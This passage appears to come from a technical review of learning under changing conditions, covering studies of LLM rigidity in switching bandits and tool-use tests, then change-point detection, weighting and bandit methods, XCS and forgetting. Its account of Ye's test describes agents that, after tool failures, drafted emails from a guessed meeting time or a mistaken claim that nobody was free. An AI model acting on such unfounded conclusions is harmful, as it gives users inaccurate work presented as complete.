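Language models look much less flexible when the feedback is noisy. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 repeatedly choose between two planets, each of which could win or lose them 100 coins. The game had three states, in which the planets' chances of winning were 80% and 20%, 50% each, or 20% and 80%. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times and that even the better one could lose. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials on each of two schedules, one that went through the states in a fixed cycle and one that picked the next state at random.

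| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old best option after a change | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
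| People (reference data) | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, they switched far less often than people did, and DeepSeek hardly ever switched.

Total wins don't measure flexibility well in this game. A state ended once at least seven of the last ten choices matched its target option, or after 16 trials otherwise. Consistently choosing the better planet therefore soon ended the state, which kept totals close to the 125 wins expected from random guessing. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing. On the random schedule, Gemini won almost as often as people did, even though it switched less than half as often after a loss.

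Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictability made the models more persistent, even though they lost less after each change. Their definition of persistence may explain part of this. It counts how long a player stays with the option that was best in the last state that had one. In the fixed cycle, that option is always wrong in the next such state. On the random schedule, it is right again a quarter of the time, when the game passes through the 50–50 state and returns to the previous one. The measure as written then counts staying with the right option as perseveration. DeepSeek's averages also exceed 16 trials, the longest any state can last, so the counts must continue past the next change. The difference between DeepSeek and the other two models is too large for these problems to explain, but the effect of unpredictability is less certain.

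To look for causes, they fitted a learning model to the choices. Each option has a value Q, which moves after an outcome r of +1 or −1:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q).

The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. On the fixed schedule, the fitted rate for losses was 0.026 for DeepSeek, 0.117 for GPT-5.2 and 0.260 for Gemini, compared with 0.755 for people. An option that starts at the top value of 1 falls below zero after 27 losses in a row at DeepSeek's rate, six at GPT-5.2's, three at Gemini's and one at people's. Gemini learned about equally from wins and losses, and its persistence came instead from choices that closely followed even small differences in value. In an extended version of the model, each win also lowered the value of the option Gemini had not chosen. Wang, Ward and Zhang caution that these numbers describe behaviour and don't directly measure what happens inside a model.

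Models can also keep choosing the same option when nothing changes. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a game with two equally good options. The models almost always started with the first one, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each option half the time on average, but with a spread of ±0.45 between games, compared with ±0.18 for people. The largest possible spread is 0.5, so in most games DeepSeek must have chosen one option nearly every time.

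### When a familiar tool silently stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents while they did office tasks, whereas players in card games and bandits only have to follow the feedback. A harness is the program that gives a language model tools and records its work. In each run, simulated users made 90 requests, such as finding a meeting time and drafting an email about it. The agent had three groups of five tools for finding a time. All 15 took the same inputs and did the same job, but only one group worked at any moment, and the other two returned only a failure message.

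Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then B worked instead. After turn 40, each run split into three copies with the same history. In one copy A worked again, in another C worked for the first time, and in the control B kept working. After turn 65, the two copies that had changed each split in the same three ways. Ye ran this tree 16 times for each of four models.

The target share s_k is the fraction of the agent's calls to these three groups, after the k-th boundary, that went to the group that worked. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares:

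Φ = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K.

Ye also recorded how many turns the agent completed. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the supporting tools it needed, and took no forbidden action. Each cell below gives the average Φ and then the completion rate after turn 40.

| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
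| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 / 98% | 0.27 / 100% | 0.14 / 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 / 94% | 0.41 / 75% | 0.38 / 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 / 100% | 0.31 / 99% | 0.06 / 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 / 80% | 0.45 / 74% | 0.15 / 39% |

Ye distinguishes two profiles. In "concentration", which DeepSeek often showed, the agent commits to one group and keeps calling it after it fails. In "retention", which was typical of GPT-5.5, the agent calls the working group along with others.

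In the transcripts of two runs, the agent carried on with a broken tool. In one, DeepSeek chose group A at the start and never switched. At turn 41 both of its calls failed, so it took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. In the other, MiMo made eight calls to groups A and B in that turn, all of which failed, and never tried C. It mistook these failures for evidence that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email asking for other days.

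A wrong call counts as perseveration only if the agent had already adopted the rule it persists with. Ye counted an agent as having adopted group B if at least 80% of its calls just before turn 41 went to that group. DeepSeek met this test in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, when DeepSeek missed group C, it always went back to B, and Gemini did so 93% of the time. MiMo met the test in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never settling on a working group.

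### The accuracy score penalises hedging

GPT-5.5 completed 98% of its turns in the control condition but has the second-lowest accuracy in that column, because the formula lowers the score for extra calls even when the agent completes the task. An agent that called all three groups once on every turn would complete every task, but its share would always be a third, so Φ would be 1/9 after two boundaries and 1/27 after three. Those scores are close to the 0 that an agent would get if it never called a working tool.

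Compared with each model's own control, DeepSeek's accuracy dropped by half when the working group returned to A, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. MiMo did better after that change than in its control because it had never stopped preferring A. Hedging didn't fully protect GPT-5.5. Its completion rate fell to 87% when group C took over for the first time, and to 69% when the working group went from A to B, back to A and then to C.

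However, hedging requires extra calls, which take time and use up rate limits, and Ye doesn't treat it as simply good or bad. The delivery agent would be hedging if it sent every urgent parcel twice, once with each carrier.

GPT-5.5 may also have hedged because it couldn't tell that the groups were duplicates. In two other domains, Ye described the same tools either as parts of one service or as rival providers. Under the rival-provider description, agents called fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched comparisons. In one domain, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups to calling about one, and its Φ rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini also narrowed its choice there, but to a group that didn't work.

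### An instruction to switch after failure

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently, switch to another group as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. This instruction describes a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The figures with the instruction come from eight runs per model.

| Model | Φ without | Φ with | Turns without any working group after the first change to C |
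|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

Much of GPT-5.5's gain in Φ probably comes from the ban on mixing groups, since Φ rises when an agent stops mixing them as a hedge. The last column is better evidence that the instruction helped, because it counts only turns on which the agent missed the working group altogether. In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek tried B, A and then C in a single turn, and used only C afterwards. The two models that responded to the instruction score higher on a general capability index than the other two, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

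The instruction suits these tools because each group either always works or always fails, whereas carriers fail only some of the time. Suppose the delivery agent switches carrier after every late parcel. If carriers A and B fail at rates a and b, the agent's long-run failure rate would be 2ab/(a + b). With b fixed at 10%, this is 6.7% in the good regime, where always using A gives 5%. After the change, it is 14% in the mild version and 18% in the severe one, while always using B gives 10% in both. Switching prevents the 95% failure rate of staying with A in the severe version, but the agent keeps sending parcels back to the worse carrier. Methods that weigh several outcomes before switching can do better.

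Clearer error messages helped much less than the instruction. In a small check, failed tools returned errors marking them as temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy over five runs was 0.05, down from 0.06, and DeepSeek's average over four runs also hardly changed. So the agents' failure to notice a broken tool was not the only problem.

Ye repeated parts of the test in a second harness, where three of the models showed the same profiles over four runs each. In six runs, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 hedged when group C took over, much as GPT-5.5 did, and completed 99% of its turns. When group A came back, Opus 4.8 sent 97% of its calls to A.

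### Newer models and a hidden rule

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, includes models from the GPT-6 generation. For each case, the agent reads a list of numbers and chooses one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule uses a few of the numbers to determine the best response. Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up examples and see how well every response would have done. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. It stops using one number and starts using another, and the effect of a third reverses.

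Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 67%, GPT-6 Sol 62%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53% and GPT-6 Luna 35%. Among the six models that had learned something before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. Some drop is expected from any agent that hasn't yet noticed the change, but all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

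In a control without the change, the models scored 6.2 points higher on average, and DeepSeek scored 14.7 points higher. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly rose, so its main difficulty was working out the rule in the first place.

Wang, Lai and colleagues also had the agents report what they believed the rule to be, before the change and at the end. The two reports were identical in 36% of the episodes where they could be compared, and in 66% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents more often noticed that a different number now mattered than that a familiar number now had the opposite effect. They noticed only the replacement in 17.7% of episodes and only the reversal in 4.1%. The reversal more closely matches the problem of a stale rule, because the agent has to contradict something it already believes. It is also harder to score on, because the agent must get the direction right both before and after the change.

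Repeating old tests should expose a reversal, and agents that did so more often were generally better at identifying what had changed. But the average score was slightly lower, by 2 points, when every agent had to run more tests. Wang, Lai and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative examples, but did not measure this directly.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The same kind of model can appear almost perfect at card sorting yet keep using a broken tool. Differences between the tests explain much of this contrast.

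| Test | Does the agent know that a change may come? | Does one failure prove a change? | Can the agent hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, once it has found the rule | No |
| Switching bandit (Wang, Ward and Zhang) | Yes | No | No |
| Tool groups (Ye) | No | Yes, but nobody tells the agent this | Yes |
| Hidden rule (Wang, Lai and colleagues) | No | No, because its own rule may be incomplete | No, but it can run tests |

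Models did best when they were warned that the rule could change and a single failure was enough to show that it had. The bandit prompt gave the same warning, but a loss there could also be bad luck, and the models mostly treated it as such. With the tools, one failure should have been enough, but the agent had no reason to expect a change and could often finish the job without finding out what was wrong. No model took more than one of these four tests, so differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement.

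The tests also never made the agent rely on a lesson it had written earlier. The card, bandit and tool tests kept the full history in the prompt, and the hidden-rule test removed past cases but kept the agent's own experiments. The delivery agent would face outdated notes, noisy feedback and no warning all at once, and none of these experiments covers that combination. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls for tests that compare ways of keeping memory after a change, and Ye names tools that fail at random as a next step.

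## Weighting recent evidence and rival rules

An agent choosing a parcel carrier could switch after every late delivery, which ignores all but the latest outcome, or average its whole record, which gives last year's deliveries the same weight as yesterday's. Other methods fall between these extremes by giving recent outcomes more weight than old ones. Some track how well a single rule works, and others divide weight among rules that disagree.

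### A plain average and a recency-weighted one

Let V be the estimated success rate of "urgent → carrier A", and let r be the latest outcome, 1 for on time and 0 for late. After the nth use, a plain average changes by

V ← V + (1/n)(r − V).

The step 1/n shrinks as the record grows, so the thousandth outcome moves V by at most a thousandth. A recency-weighted update keeps the step fixed:

V ← V + α(r − V).

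This is the update that Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted to language models' choices, with α as the learning rate. An outcome from k uses ago has weight α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.1, the latest outcome counts for 10%, the one before it 9%, and one from 22 uses ago about 1%.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* uses both approaches to model how people judge automated advice. Its count-based model assumes that the automation's true reliability never changes, which is the condition where a plain average works best.

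Suppose carrier A has delivered 95% of 1,000 urgent parcels on time and its success rate then falls to 5%. After n more uses, the expected plain average is (950 + 0.05n)/(1,000 + n), which takes 1,000 uses to fall to one half. The expected recency-weighted estimate is 0.05 + 0.9(1 − α)^n, which drops below one half after seven uses when α = 0.1. The table also covers the mild version, where the agent switches only after the estimate drops below carrier B's 90%.

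| Update | Severe version: uses until below 50% | Mild version: uses until below 90% | Standard deviation in the good regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average after 1,000 uses | just over 1,000 | 334 | 0.7 points |
| α = 0.01 | 69 | 29 | 1.5 points |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 5.0 points |
| α = 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 9.2 points |

The last column shows that faster adaptation makes the estimate noisier. While the true success rate stays at p, the variance of the recency-weighted estimate settles at p(1 − p) × α/(2 − α). With α = 0.1, the estimate is only as precise as a plain average of 19 outcomes, however long the record is. Its standard deviation of 5 points equals the difference between carriers A and B in the good regime. A single late parcel lowers A's V from 0.95 to 0.855, below B's 0.90, so an agent that always picks the higher estimate would drop the better carrier. It might never go back, because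 A's estimate can't recover unless the agent sends more parcels by A.

### What should set the learning rate

The agent would do better with a low learning rate during a regime and a high one just after a change. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity through noisy measurements, shows what the rate should depend on. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write its learning rate as

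α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the agent's current uncertainty about the true value, v is the volatility (how much that value tends to move between observations), and s is the stochasticity (how much single outcomes scatter around it). If w + v is 1 and s is 9, the learning rate is 0.1. Raising v by 8 increases the rate to 0.5, while raising s by 90 instead lowers it to 0.01.

Volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes harder to predict, but they call for opposite responses. Piray and Daw point out that the order of outcomes can distinguish them, because volatility makes neighbouring outcomes more alike and stochasticity makes them less alike. Five late parcels in a row suggest that carrier A has changed, while five scattered among a hundred suggest ordinary bad luck.

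### Bayesian online change-point detection

The Kalman filter suits a value that drifts. For a value that stays constant and then jumps, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The agent doesn't know the run length, so it keeps a probability for each possible length and a separate record of the outcomes that would belong to a run of that length.

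The agent also needs a hazard rate h, the assumed probability of a change at each step. In general the hazard can depend on how long the current regime has lasted. It is constant if regime lengths follow a geometric distribution, and a mean length of 100 parcels gives h = 0.01. After each outcome, the agent takes the probability π_r that run length r had given to that outcome and updates

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π_r × (1 − h),

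P(run restarts at 0) ∝ Σ_r P(r) × π_r × h.

It then rescales the results to sum to 1. To predict the next outcome, it averages the predictions made under each run length, weighted by that run length's probability. A cumulative-sum detector, by contrast, adds up evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose the delivery agent has sent 200 urgent parcels by carrier A, and 10 of them were late. The agent starts out certain that all 200 belong to one regime, sets h to 0.01, and assumes that every success rate is equally likely in a new regime. Then several parcels in a row are late.

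| Late parcels in a row | Probability that the old regime continues | Predicted success of the next parcel | Recency-weighted estimate, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 4 | 8% | 27% | 62% |

After one late parcel, the change-point method still ranks carrier A higher, while the fixed learning rate already ranks B higher. After four, the change-point method has shifted much further towards B than the fixed learning rate has. The probability that the old regime continues is 91% after the second late parcel and 50% after the third. If the hazard rate h is ten times lower, the agent needs only about one more late parcel to reach the same degree of doubt, so a rough guess at h may be good enough when the change is severe.

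A mild change takes much longer to establish than a severe one. If the agent already knew the possible failure rates, each parcel after the severe change would multiply the odds in favour of a change by about 14 on average, and each parcel after the mild change by about 1.25. Overcoming initial odds of 99 to 1 against a change would take about two parcels after the severe change and about 20 after the mild one.

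Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements from drilling a well, daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and dates of coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the inferred restarts closely matched abrupt changes in the average. Computation grows with every observation, but an agent can keep it roughly constant by discarding very unlikely run lengths. The method also assumes that successive regimes are independent, which is a more important limit for the delivery agent. Each new run starts from the same prior belief, so the agent has to relearn carrier A's reliability when the depot reopens, even though it learned this earlier.

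### A simpler model with a moving learning rate

Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, replaced the full set of run lengths with one estimate and a learning rate that changes at every step. Their model considers only whether a change occurred on the latest trial, as the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the rate as

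α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ.

Ω is the probability that a change has just happened. The relative uncertainty τ is high when the learner has seen little of the current regime, and falls as it sees more. In a task with numbers from 0 to 300, the model calculates

Ω = U h / [U h + N(1 − h)],

where U is the probability of the latest number if the average has just jumped to a random place, and N is its probability if nothing has changed.

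Suppose the learner expects 150, the numbers have a standard deviation of 10, h is 0.1 and τ is 0.1. If the next number is 155, Ω is about 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.11, so the estimate moves by about half a point. If the next number is 190, Ω is about 0.97 and the estimate moves almost all the way to 190. With a standard deviation of 25, 190 is much less surprising, so the learning rate is only 0.17.

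A parcel is either late or on time, so one late parcel is weaker evidence of a change than a number four standard deviations from its expected value. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and an unknown new success rate, the first late parcel from a carrier that usually fails 5% of the time gives an Ω of only about 0.09. The simplified model also doesn't keep competing run lengths, so it can't reinterpret that first failure after several more, as Adams and MacKay's method can. It therefore suits large, obvious jumps better than evidence that builds gradually from successes and failures.

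The basic model also has to be given a value for h. *A delta-rule approximation to Bayesian inference in change-point problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) describes a hierarchical version that can work when the frequency of changes is unknown.

### Whether people adjust their learning rates

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world changes more often. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. Each rectangle showed the reward they would receive if they chose it and its colour was correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants started with each phase.

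People had higher fitted learning rates in the volatile phase (p < 0.005), regardless of which phase came first. A Bayesian learner that estimated the volatility from the outcomes matched their average rates to within one standard error. According to the supplement by Behrens and colleagues, it also predicted 87% of individual choices, compared with 85% for a model with one fitted learning rate per person and 86% for one with a separate rate for each phase. The differences are small, but the Bayesian learner had no fitted parameters for learning.

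In a second experiment, 18 people did a similar task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in their anterior cingulate cortex rose with the estimated volatility. Later evidence has made it less certain that volatility drove this activity. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* cites a more recent study in which prediction errors seemed to drive it.

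In experiments by Nassar and colleagues, people predicted a noisy number whose average occasionally jumped, and the amount of noise differed between blocks of trials. According to Piray and Daw's summary, people's learning rates rose after jumps and with the size of the error, but were lower in noisier blocks. In *Consistency within change*, 219 people did a version of the task twice, and both times their learning rates rose at the change and levelled off within a few trials.

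The evidence that people can separate change from noise is weaker. Piray and Daw object that experiments like those of Behrens and colleagues could not vary noise independently, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome also fixes its variance. They argue that a person who underestimates noise may mistake it for volatility, and that researchers who test only volatility can make the same mistake when interpreting their results.

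Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied both volatility and noise. Seventy people chose between two shapes that won and lost them different amounts of money over six blocks of 60 trials. Their learning rates rose with volatility, as expected, but did not fall consistently with noise. When volatility was low, they even rose with noise (p = 0.031). An ideal Bayesian learner responded correctly to both. Pulcu and Browning reproduced the human pattern by making that learner's estimates of volatility and noise coarser, which suggests that people try to separate the two but do so imprecisely.

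Other experiments disagree about volatility itself:

- In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people alternated at random between a stable casino and a volatile one. They used higher learning rates in the volatile one, and a second experiment with 51 people replicated the result.
- McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied volatility and noise independently in 80 people and then in 160. They replicated the general increase in learning from positive outcomes.
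- *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found the opposite. Adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment, though they adapted in another way, by making more random choices.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers infer a learning rate from choices. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) warn that fitted parameters can mislead when the model leaves out part of the behaviour. For example, random choices can help a person find a new best option without any change in how fast they learn. The experiments support adjusting to change, but people are not a reliable model for an agent that must also recognise noise. An agent with the weakness that Pulcu and Browning found might mistake scattered delays for a change and overreact to each late parcel.

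### Multiplicative weights

So far the agent has estimated how well one rule works. It could instead keep several rules and move weight between them as they succeed and fail. Suppose one rule predicts that urgent parcels sent by carrier A will arrive on time, and a rival predicts that they will be late. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0. In the good regime, the first rule's average loss is 0.05 per parcel and the second's is 0.95. After the severe change these figures swap, so the difference is 0.9 in both regimes.

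The multiplicative-weights method gives every rule i a weight w_i, starting at 1, and after each round updates it according to the rule's loss ℓ_i:

w_i ← w_i × e^{−ηℓ_i}.

The agent then follows each rule with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, or averages the rules' predictions, weighted by those shares. The learning rate η determines how strongly a loss affects a rule's weight. If η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule gave to the outcome, this update is Bayes' rule.

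After many rounds, a rule's weight is e^{−ηL_i}, where L_i is its total loss, so the order of the losses makes no difference. With η = 1, the pessimistic rule's weight after 200 parcels in the good regime is e^{−180} times its rival's. The pessimistic rule must then do better by the same margin for another 200 parcels before the weights are equal again, so this method has the same delay as the plain average.

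Its guarantee explains why people use it anyway. Let N be the number of rules, T the number of rounds and L* the total loss of the best single rule. The total weight W starts at N and ends no lower than e^{−ηL*}, the weight of that best rule. If the agent's average loss in a round is m, Hoeffding's inequality implies that W shrinks in that round by at least a factor of e^{−ηm + η²/8}. Combining these facts over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

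agent's total loss ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The excess over L* is called the regret. With the best choice of η, it is at most √(T ln N / 2), or about 19 for two rules and 1,000 parcels. This bound holds however carriers behave, as long as losses lie between 0 and 1.

But after a regime change, the best single rule may be a poor standard. If carrier A fails severely after 500 of the 1,000 parcels, each rule has an expected total loss of 500, so an agent could satisfy the guarantee while being wrong half the time.

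### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced a small change that lets a beaten rule return. After the loss update, which gives intermediate weights v_i, every rule passes a fraction h of its weight to the others in equal parts:

w_i ← (1 − h)v_i + [h/(N − 1)] × (sum of the other rules' v).

The fraction h plays the same role as a hazard rate. With two rules and h = 0.01, a rule that has done badly for years keeps about 1% of the total weight. When it starts to do better by 0.9 per round, its weight relative to its rival grows by a factor of e^{0.9}, or about 2.5, each round. It starts behind by 99 to 1, and ln(99)/0.9 is 5.1, so it takes the lead in the sixth round. Sharing after every round shortens this to about five rounds, because the losing rule's weight settles at 1.7% rather than 1% and then receives a little more each round.

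Fixed share recovers faster but makes more errors while nothing changes, because the 1.7% of weight on the wrong rule adds about 1.5 wrong predictions per 100 parcels. A larger share would shorten the recovery but add more errors, so the agent still faces the stability-plasticity trade-off. Fixed share can restore an old rule intact, whereas Adams and MacKay's change-point detection method starts each regime from the same prior. But fixed share can only choose among rules that the agent already has.

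Its guarantee compares the agent with the best sequence of rules that switches m times. The derivation treats every possible sequence as a separate rule, with an initial weight that depends on h and how often the sequence switches. The same argument as before then bounds the regret by

[ln N + m ln((N − 1)/h) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − h))]/η + ηT/8.

In the example with 1,000 parcels and a change halfway, the best sequence has an expected loss of 50. With h = 0.01 and η = 0.35, the agent's expected loss is at most about 138, compared with 500 for either rule on its own. With η = 1, which made the recovery quick, the bound is about 190. Choosing the best values in advance requires knowing how many rounds and changes to expect.

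The guarantee also requires the agent to see the loss of every rule in every round. The two predictions about carrier A meet this requirement because each parcel sent by A tests both. If the agent sends all its urgent parcels by carrier B, it gets no new evidence about either prediction.

### When the agent sees only the carrier it used

A choice between carriers is therefore a bandit problem, in which the agent observes only the outcome of the option it picks. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) compare several methods for a bandit whose success rates stay fixed for a time and then jump. They measure regret against an agent that always knows the current best option. Padakandla notes that regret as a measure emphasises the rewards an agent collects along the way rather than the quality of its final policy.

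One method, EXP3.S, adapts fixed share by estimating the losses the agent couldn't see. Most of the other methods use an upper confidence bound (UCB). The agent adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large for options with little evidence, so the agent tries them occasionally.

Standard UCB averages the whole record, so Garivier and Moulines study two ways to favour recent evidence. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past outcome by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. Its average for option i is

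X̄(i) = Σ γ^{t−s} X_s(i) / N(i), with N(i) = Σ γ^{t−s},

where X_s(i) is the reward at step s and both sums cover the steps at which the agent chose i. Sliding-window UCB uses a plain average of the outcomes from the last τ steps (here τ is a number of steps). In that version the bonus, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

√(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / N(i)),

where N(i) is the number of times the agent chose i within the window and ξ is a constant.

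In both methods, N(i) falls when the agent stops using an option, because the evidence for that option keeps aging while the agent uses others. The bonus therefore grows until the agent tries the option again. The delivery agent can discover this way that carrier A has recovered.

The worse an option seems, the less often the agent retries it. With 10,000 parcels and one change, Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of about 607 parcels. With ξ = 0.5 and the averages treated as exact, the two carriers' sums balance when the agent sends about 4 of every 607 parcels by carrier A after the severe change, and about 62 after the mild one. In the good regime, it would send about 173 by carrier B, more than a quarter of the window. Because B is only 5 percentage points worse, this adds about nine late parcels per window.

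Garivier and Moulines prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. When nothing changes, the regret of a good bandit method grows only with the logarithm of T, because the method almost stops trying options that look inferior. But an agent that hardly ever tries carrier A can miss its recovery for a long time. Any method with logarithmic regret in a stable world therefore has regret of at least order T/ln T in some world with changes. No method can do better than order √T in both kinds of world.

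The tuned methods come close to this limit. If Υ is the number of changes, the regret is at most of order √(ΥT) ln T for discounted UCB and √(ΥT ln T) for sliding-window UCB. These results require a rough estimate of Υ in advance, as does the guarantee for EXP3.S. If changes occur at a constant rate, the bounds grow at least in proportion to T, so they no longer guarantee that the average loss per parcel will approach zero.

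Garivier and Moulines also ran simulations with three options over 10,000 steps. Two had fixed success rates of 50% and 30%. The third started at 40%, rose to 90% at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. Standard UCB responded quickly to the rise, because it had little evidence about the third option and so gave it a large bonus. It took far longer to return to the first option after the fall, because by then it had a long record of success with the third. The discounted and sliding-window methods adapted faster overall than standard UCB and EXP3.S, with almost no difference between the two. They also did best when an option's success rate rose and fell smoothly in a cycle.

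The methods in these tests used settings suited to the length of the run and the number of changes, neither of which the delivery agent would know. Choosing a sensible memory length may matter more than choosing between discounting and a window. *Agent57* (2020) describes an agent for Atari games that uses a simplified sliding-window UCB with occasional random choices.

An agent can also infer its memory length from the outcomes. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines estimates of the run length, or time since the last change, with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible success rate for every option and picks the option with the highest draw. The run-length probabilities determine how much past data informs these draws, though the method still assumes a constant switching rate.

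### XCS and competition between written rules

Learning classifier systems let explicit rules compete. XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, keeps a population of rules that each join a condition to an action, such as "urgent, any destination → carrier A". It stores three numbers for each rule:

- The prediction p is the reward that the rule expects from its action.
- The error ε is how far that prediction is usually from the actual reward.
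- The fitness F reflects how accurate the rule is compared with other rules that propose the same action in the same situations.

When a parcel arrives, XCS finds all the rules whose conditions match it. For each action a, it calculates a vote in which fitter rules count for more:

P(a) = Σ F_j p_j / Σ F_j,

where the sums cover the matching rules that propose a. Suppose a broad rule with a fitness of 0.2 predicts 0.60 for carrier A, and a more specific rule with a fitness of 0.8 predicts 0.05. The vote for A is then 0.16. If the rules for carrier B predict 0.90, XCS chooses B, apart from occasional exploration.

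After the delivery, XCS updates the matching rules that proposed the chosen action. With r as the reward and β as a learning rate, the error and prediction change by

ε ← ε + β(|r − p| − ε),

p ← p + β(r − p).

XCS then turns the error into an accuracy κ. This is 1 if the error is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise falls steeply in proportion to (ε/ε₀)^{−ν}, where ν is often 5. Fitness moves towards the rule's share of the total accuracy:

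F ← F + β(κ/Σκ − F).

In XCS, a rule's prediction is a recency-weighted average of reward, but its fitness depends on how accurate that prediction is, rather than on the reward itself. A rule that correctly predicts a 95% failure rate for carrier A has the same error, 0.095, as one that correctly predicts a 95% success rate, so XCS can keep both. An older kind of classifier system, which bases fitness on reward, tends to lose rules that predict failure.

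Suppose carrier A's rule starts with a prediction of 0.95, β is 0.2, and four urgent parcels are late in a row. The prediction falls to 0.39 while the error rises from 0.095 to 0.43. The rule's fitness may fall during this transition if more accurate rivals exist. If the failures continue, the error falls again and the same rule reliably predicts that carrier A will deliver urgent parcels late.

Accuracy also favours rules that add a missing condition, if the agent can observe it. If the depot is open half the time, "urgent → carrier A" predicts 0.5 and has an error of 0.5. The rules "urgent and depot open → carrier A" and "urgent and depot shut → carrier A" each have an error of 0.095. With ν = 5, each is about 4,000 times as accurate as the first rule by XCS's measure. A genetic algorithm creates such rules by combining and altering existing ones, so the system doesn't have to start with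 the right conditions.

In a 1999 study, Hartley compared XCS with an older system called NEWBOOLE on tasks of sorting items into two categories. When the categories changed during learning, XCS adapted faster, partly because it keeps rules for wrong answers. If a wrong answer becomes right, XCS can correct the prediction of a rule it already has, whereas a system that keeps only successful rules has to find a new one. The advantage should be greatest when a change reverses the answers but leaves the useful conditions the same, as in the severe delivery case. A change that makes a different feature relevant would still require new rules.

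Noise makes the method less dependable. In the mild version, a correct prediction of 75% success still has an average error of 0.375, because each delivery either succeeds or fails. XCS therefore treats an unreliable carrier much the same as a badly written rule. It can also lose rules from regimes that don't return for a long time, because the genetic algorithm breeds new rules from those currently in use but deletes from the whole set when the population is full. During a long depot closure, rules for an open depot may gradually disappear even though they are still true.

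## Forgetting by windows, decay and retraction

XCS deletes rules to make room for new ones, so it can lose true rules during a long depot closure. An agent can also forget on purpose, to remove rules that have become false. It can't observe directly that a rule is false, so each method of forgetting relies on an indirect sign.

| Method | Sign that a rule is false | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
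| Window | No recent example supports the rule | The situation may not have come up lately |
| Decay by age | The agent wrote the rule long ago | Old rules can still be true |
| Decay by disuse | The agent hasn't used the rule lately | Some true rules matter only rarely, and the agent may use a false one every day |
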